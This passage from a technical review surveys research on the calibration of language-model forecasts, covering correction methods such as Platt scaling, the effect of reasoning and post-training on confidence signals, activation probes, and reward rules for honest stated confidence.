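The tournaments' headline scores measure accuracy and don't include an ECE or another direct measure of calibration. They still provide some indirect evidence about it, because FutureEval's formula penalizes overconfidence severely. If the Pros give an event 10%, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points. One such mistake in the spring tournament's 99 questions would have lowered their average score by 2.3 points per question, nearly twice the gap between the teams. A bot team that ties with the Pros can't be making many mistakes like that. It is probably better calibrated than the 2025 team, although sharper forecasts and better research could also account for much of the gain.

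The evidence is mixed on whether better or newer bare models are better calibrated. In the larger test above, Qwen3-8B was the worst at ranking events and the worst calibrated, while Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at both. But newer Claude models didn't have better Brier scores than Opus 4.1 on Polymarket questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with known answers, found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated and that newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. To settle this, a study would have to give each generation of models the same future questions and the same prompt, and report an ECE for each, but none of these studies does all three.

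Prediction markets would be the natural benchmark, since researchers generally regard their prices as well calibrated. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* uses prices as the best approximation to true probabilities, but it justifies this on general grounds and doesn't measure their calibration. The closest measurement is the crowd's ECE of 0.055 in the table above, which combines Metaculus forecasts with Polymarket prices. Nel puts superforecasters at about 0.03 to 0.05. On the same questions as the crowd, the uncorrected forecasts of bare models have an ECE of 0.104 to 0.164, about two to three times the crowd's. The crowd could follow the news while each question was open, but news mostly helps forecasters distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster without news can still be calibrated by keeping its probabilities closer to the overall frequency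 of events.

### Confidence in a forecast probability

A calibrated forecast of 60% can still rest on very little evidence. To measure this, Dai and colleagues trained a small model they call a Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. It takes the question and another model's forecast as input and combines five Beta distributions into one distribution over the event's probability. The mean of that distribution is the corrected forecast, and its variance is the measure of uncertainty.

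They trained it on the outcomes of 7,824 resolved questions and on human forecasts for the same questions. The Metaculus forecasts came from individual people, so they show how much forecasters disagreed. For Polymarket, they used the range of prices over the life of the market, which shows how much opinion changed over time rather than how much people disagreed.

Correction improved Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, lowering ECE from 0.104 to 0.027 and the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, and raising AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742. With ten bins and this many questions, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an ECE of about 0.02, so there is little room to improve it further. The human forecasts mainly improved the ranking. They lowered ECE for Sonnet 4 and Llama but raised it slightly for the two Qwen models.

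To test the variance, the researchers checked whether forecasts with higher variance had worse Brier scores. They did for all the models. The spread of repeated forecasts from the same model also tracked the scores, but it became less informative where uncertainty was high. Stated confidence was noisy and had little relation to the errors.

This is weaker support for the variance than it appears. A Beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean m has the variance

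m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1)

and a calibrated forecast of m has an expected Brier score of m(1 − m). The same factor is in both. Beta(10, 10) and Beta(2, 18) rest on the same amount of evidence in the sense that α + β is 20 for each. But the first has a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.012 and an expected Brier score of 0.25, while the second has a mean of 0.1, a variance of 0.004 and an expected Brier score of 0.09. The variance would therefore predict errors even if the calibrator had learned nothing except that forecasts near 50% are often far from the outcome. A stricter test would compare forecasts with the same mean and different variances.

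The same test may also underrate stated confidence. A forecaster can be fully confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, yet a 50% forecast has the worst expected Brier score of any calibrated forecast. If the models took "confidence" to mean confidence in the probability, sensible answers would be only weakly related to the Brier score. It's doubtful that they did, given how inconsistent models are about coins, but the test can't rule it out.

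### Predicting their own success

A model's estimate of whether it can complete a task is also a forecast. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The researchers removed unsuitable ones, leaving 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs. That gives an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, worse than answering 50% every time. The model was much better at ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 that it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. With only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems, the standard error of that AUROC is at least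 0.10. The model was clearly overconfident, although choosing only problems that looked easy to it probably increased the overconfidence, because this favored problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

If a model is consistently overconfident, a simple formula can correct its forecasts without changing the model. The usual approach adjusts the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero at a probability of 0.5, so halving them moves a forecast toward 0.5. For example, a forecast of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Halving that gives 1.47, which converts back to a probability of 0.81.

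| Original forecast | Log-odds | Half the log-odds | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.10 | 0.25 |

The forecasts move towards 50%, but their order stays the same, and so does AUROC. A more general version multiplies the log-odds by a number a and adds a number b:

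corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

A value of a below 1 corrects overconfidence, a value above 1 corrects excessive caution, and b shifts all the forecasts up or down if the model predicts "yes" too often or too rarely.

The factor of one half is only an example. To find the right values, an analyst needs past forecasts with known outcomes, made by the same model with the same prompt on similar questions. The events must also postdate the model's training cutoff. If some outcomes were in the training data, the model will look more reliable than it is and the correction will be too weak. The analyst should then check the result on questions not used in the fitting. Dai and colleagues fitted their Platt scaling on 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025 and tested it on later ones.

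Small samples give imprecise estimates of calibration. If forecasts of 0.95 come true 81% of the time, the frequency observed in a sample of twenty has a standard error of about 0.09, which makes it hard to distinguish 0.81 from 0.95. Fitting a single curve to forecasts at every confidence level helps, because all of them contribute to estimating the curve's two parameters.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling slightly improved the Brier scores of the platform's bots from the first half of 2025, by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Many of the successful bots also kept their forecasts from getting too close to 0 or 1. This correction is cruder, but it limits the penalty for misreading a single question, which can be very large under a logarithmic score.

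A correction stops working when the forecasts or the questions change. Dai and colleagues applied the formulas they had fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket questions to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, and calibration got worse. The ECE of Qwen3-32B rose from 0.097 to 0.148 with Platt scaling, and to 0.141 with isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a series of rising steps instead of a curve.

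The likely reason is a different mix of outcomes. If most events in the fitting data didn't happen, the correction lowers forecasts. For example, a shift of b = −1 turns 0.50 into 0.27. On a platform where about half the events happen, that shift makes good forecasts too low. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, since corrected forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 83% of the time on the original questions but only about 60% on Kalshi.

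A new model version, a search tool or a switch from single forecasts to averages can make an old correction obsolete in the same way. If averaging has already pulled extreme forecasts towards 50%, halving the log-odds will make them too cautious. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, bot makers disagreed about whether to push final forecasts further from 50% or leave them alone, and they may all be right about their own bots. Platt scaling worsened the calibration of a Qwen model that other researchers had already trained for forecasting, raising its ECE from 0.046 to 0.061.

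The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator performed better on Kalshi, lowering the ECE of Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.059 and that of Qwen3-8B from 0.116 to 0.061. It uses the question as well as the forecast probability, so it can adjust a 70% forecast about an election differently from a 70% forecast about a product launch. However, it needs much more data, namely several thousand resolved questions with people's forecasts for each.

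## How reasoning and further training change the two signals

The main tests on financial news used GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which answered immediately. Current models usually write out a chain of reasoning first, so a researcher has to find the token where the answer begins. The probability of that token doesn't mean the same thing as the probability of the first token in an immediate answer.

### What the answer token measures after reasoning

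If the prompt is P and the reasoning is R, the network computes p(A | P, R), the probability of answer A given both. The probability of A before the reasoning starts is an average over every chain of reasoning the model could write:

p(A | P) = Σ_R p(R | P) · p(A | P, R)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains on a news item conclude that a company's shares will rise, 40% conclude that they will fall, and the model then gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer the chain reached. Before the reasoning starts, the probability that the model will answer "rise" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. But anyone who runs the prompt once will see a probability of 0.99 for either "rise" or "fall", depending on the chain.

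The probabilities of real answer tokens can be even closer to 1. In the mathematics tests by Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B used reasoning on a hard set of word problems and got 81.0% right. The ECE of its answer tokens and the largest gap in any bin were both 0.190, which is one minus the accuracy. All the answers must therefore have been in the top bin, with an average probability of almost exactly 1. Even the wrong answers, nearly a fifth of the total, must have averaged above 0.99. By the time the model answers, it is mostly copying a conclusion it has already written, and the token probability measures how reliably it copies.

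### Agreement across repeated runs

The obvious way to estimate p(A | P), the probability of answer A given prompt P, is to run the prompt many times and count the answers. This added little when GPT-4o answered with a single letter, because one query gave the probability directly, but one query doesn't give it when a model reasons before answering.

In the tests by Zollo and colleagues, agreement across 100 further replies ranked right answers above wrong ones much better than either signal did. It was also better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.090, compared with 0.296 for the answer tokens' probabilities and 0.268 for stated confidence.

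Generating a hundred replies per question takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues looked for a method that needs fewer. They had each model answer a set of practice questions a few times and recorded whether the answers matched. One match or mismatch is weak evidence of the agreement rate, but over many questions the matches average out to it. A simple classifier can therefore learn to predict agreement from the network's activations at the end of a single reply, without anyone marking the answers. With five replies per practice question, this method had an ECE of 0.084 and an AUROC of 0.708. Its calibration matched that of the 100-reply method, but its AUROC was well below that method's 0.836.

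The agreement rate, which is the share of runs that give the most common answer, depends on the temperature, so it shouldn't be taken literally as a probability. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that its developer had trained to forecast news events. As they raised the temperature from 0.2 to about 1.6, the agreement rate fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%.

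Agreement among a model's answers can also understate its accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had models without any assistant training reason through school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, even though well below 100% of the replies gave it.

Zollo and colleagues also used only questions with known answers. Agreement, like the first-token probability, will probably rank forecasts less well than it ranks answers to such questions.

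### Forecasts that reasoning barely changes

Reasoning may matter less in forecasting than in mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B on short-answer questions about news events, such as which court will hold a rapper's first hearing. The questions come from the OpenForesight collection, and most prompts include up to five retrieved news articles.

The researchers gave the model an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer immediately, and compared its answers with those from normal runs. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer 67% of the time on the 302 test questions, and 64% and 56% of the time on two sets of questions from outside the training distribution. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points.

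Reasoning hardly changed the model's stated confidence (the rank correlation between confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90), but it raised the probability of the leading answer on about two-thirds of the questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and left the model committed to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Token probabilities therefore rose far more often than answers improved, which made overconfidence worse.

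This is a reason to record the token probabilities before the reasoning starts. Sarfati and colleagues took the model's eight likeliest immediate answers, computed the entropy of their probabilities and divided the questions into thirds:

| Spread of the immediate answers | Right when answering at once | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 54% | 56% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% |
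| Highest third | 9% | 13% |

The three groups alone imply an AUROC of about 0.73 for the immediate answers, compared with roughly 0.54 to 0.57 for GPT-4o on stock news. But the probabilities were poorly calibrated in the lowest third, where the model put nearly all the probability on one answer and was wrong almost half the time.

The ranking probably looks so good because OpenForesight questions vary widely in difficulty. The 8B model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the prompt contained the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when it didn't. A score that only detected whether the articles name an obvious candidate would do well on these questions, but it would be much less useful for forecasting share prices.

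### Reading confidence from the activations

A model's activations may contain information about its accuracy that neither signal reveals. To look for it, Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take the activations as input and predict whether the model's answer will turn out to be right. Training a probe doesn't change the model.

For the 8B forecaster, the researchers tried probes at all 36 layers and at several points in the text. Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The best-calibrated probe used activations from late in the reasoning. They also trained probes on two of Zhipu AI's GLM models.

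| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The results for the Eternis model don't support Sarfati and colleagues' conclusion that overconfidence arises less because a model lacks information about its own accuracy than because it reports that information badly. The probe ranks answers no better than stated confidence does. It is better calibrated, but that isn't surprising, because it was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while stated confidence was not corrected. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Using the same marked answers to replace each stated confidence with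 the accuracy observed at that level would probably close most of the calibration gap.

The GLM results are stronger evidence, since relabelling can't improve a ranking. In some replies, the reasoning already contained the answer or a probability, which gave the probe a shortcut. Without those replies, the probe's AUROC lead was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval just includes zero. So in at least one model, the activations held information about accuracy that the stated figure lacked. Some of that information may be about the question, such as whether the articles name a likely answer, rather than about the model's own uncertainty.

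The forecasting tests don't compare the probes with token probabilities, but a test on competition mathematics does. On 580 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a probe applied just before the final answer had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the token probabilities of the whole reply.

A probe can detect changes in a forecast that the written reasoning doesn't show. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the 8B model's prompts one at a time. This moved the stated probability by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of those, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt, but the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of them.

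### What human feedback did to token probabilities

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. The largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probabilities looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce replies that people prefer. Changing the temperature largely fixed this on several tests, so the training had mostly pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and left the information in them intact.

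Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the first kind of training favours calibration. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Text prediction penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct continuation. With two possible answers, the average penalty is

−(0.6 · ln 0.7 + 0.4 · ln 0.3) = 0.696

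Lowering the probability to 0.6 would cut the penalty to 0.673. Training tends to make easy improvements like this one, and once it has made them all, the model is calibrated.

A reward for right answers has the opposite effect. If one of two answers is right 60% of the time and the other 40%, a model that picks the first with probability p has a 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) chance of being right, which is 0.52 at p = 0.6 and 0.60 at p = 1. The best policy is to put all the probability on the likelier answer, even though it is wrong 40% of the time. A reward for replies that people prefer works in a similar way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention a related incentive in benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

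Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 experiments. They measured confidence as the share of 50 replies that gave the most common answer, after grouping replies with the same meaning. Models trained only on text were nearly always well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, whatever their size. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the original and one trained to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated, but one also trained on preferences between replies was significantly worse.

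Their theory predicts that calibration will also be worse when a model can't tell in advance what answer its reasoning will reach, as in hard mathematics. If so, and if forecasts are mostly settled before the model reasons, reasoning should harm their calibration less, although preference training would still distort them.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that models trained on human feedback could often state confidence that was better calibrated than their probabilities. On the trivia collection TriviaQA, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for its probabilities. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often improved calibration further. On science questions, ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four.

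But Tian and colleagues calculated the probabilities in these comparisons by asking each question ten times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They didn't use token probabilities because many of the models were closed and didn't provide them. Their result therefore shows only that stated confidence was often better calibrated than agreement across ten replies.

Post-training also worsens the calibration of token probabilities in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, before and after assistant training. Average ECE for the token probabilities rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with the training alone, and to 0.220 when the prompt also used the chat format. Accuracy improved by about five points.

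Stated percentages did even worse, with an average ECE of 0.393 before the training and 0.608 after it in the chat format. This doesn't overturn the 2023 result, because here the models rated each of the four options separately. Three of the four are always wrong, so a model that tends to state high percentages gets a high ECE. The token probabilities of the four options come from the same distribution and can't sum to more than 1, which keeps their average low.

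The same study found that a small change to the prompt can reduce overconfidence. The models' stated confidence in an answer was 18 percentage points higher on average when the prompt presented the answer as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a rating lowered the ECE by about 0.18. Nobody seems to have tried this on forecasts.

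### Training that rewards honest confidence

If a reward for right answers makes models overconfident, a reward that also depends on the stated probability can push the other way. The OpenForesight prompts describe one. With a stated confidence of p, the model scores −(1 − p)² if its answer is right and −1 − p² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is

q² − 1 − (p − q)²

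The last term penalizes any gap between the stated confidence p and the true chance of being right q, so the expected reward is highest when p = q. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.84 when it states 0.4 and −1.09 when it states 0.9. The first term rises with q, so the expected reward is also higher when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

Both terms are needed. If the reward were the Brier term alone, −(p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that honestly stated its probability q of being right would have an expected reward of −q(1 − q). That is −0.24 when q is 0.4, but 0, the highest possible score, when q is 0. The model could therefore earn the highest score by giving an obviously wrong answer to every question and stating a confidence of 0. The OpenForesight score avoids this because it amounts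 to one point for a right answer, minus the squared error, minus a constant.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the squared error directly to the tokens in which a model writes its confidence. After the model has answered, their method takes the probability π_i that it would write each percentage c_i from 0 to 100, and computes

loss = Σ_i π_i · (y − c_i)²

If the answer is wrong and the model would write 90% or 10% with equal probability, the loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.41. Moving all the probability to 10% lowers the loss to 0.01. Over many answers with the same chance q of being right, the average loss is q(1 − q) + Σ_i π_i · (c_i − q)², where π_i is the probability that the model writes the percentage c_i. This is lowest when all the probability is on the percentage closest to q. The method requires only whether each answer was right, not the value of q, so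 it could in principle use resolved forecasts too.

The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and tested them on that set and four others.

| Model | Average ECE before | Average ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 |

The gains varied a lot between datasets. Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA and from 0.190 to 0.039 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on StrategyQA, whose questions need unstated reasoning steps. Qwen's ECE barely changed on school mathematics. None of the five datasets contains forecasts.

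There is less evidence from forecasting. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was trained with reinforcement learning on OpenForesight questions, and its stated confidence had an ECE between 0.093 and 0.150, depending on the prompts and the temperature, compared with 0.255 and 0.287 for the two GLM models. Dai and colleagues tested a Qwen model that others had trained for forecasting, and it was also much better calibrated than the general-purpose Qwen models.

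Training for forecasting seems to improve calibration, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward, since the models also differ in other ways. A better test would be to train the same model twice on the same questions, once with the squared-error term and once without. The Eternis model is also overconfident when it gives high probabilities, so a reward that favours honesty in theory doesn't guarantee it.

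### Access to log-probabilities

The signals a user can choose from often depend on what the provider makes available. Stated confidence and repeated runs work with any model. Token probabilities require an interface that returns them, as OpenAI's does for GPT-4o, and probes require the model's weights. Access to token probabilities can differ between models, so it helps to check the documentation for the exact version before designing a test around them. For a reasoning model, it also matters whether the interface returns probabilities for the answer itself and whether it allows an answer without reasoning.

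Users without access to log-probabilities still have an option that takes less computation than running every question a hundred times. Zollo and colleagues repeated their agreement method using only a model's text, and took the activations from a small open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B. The average ECE was 0.083 and the average AUROC was 0.705, almost the same as with the original model's activations.
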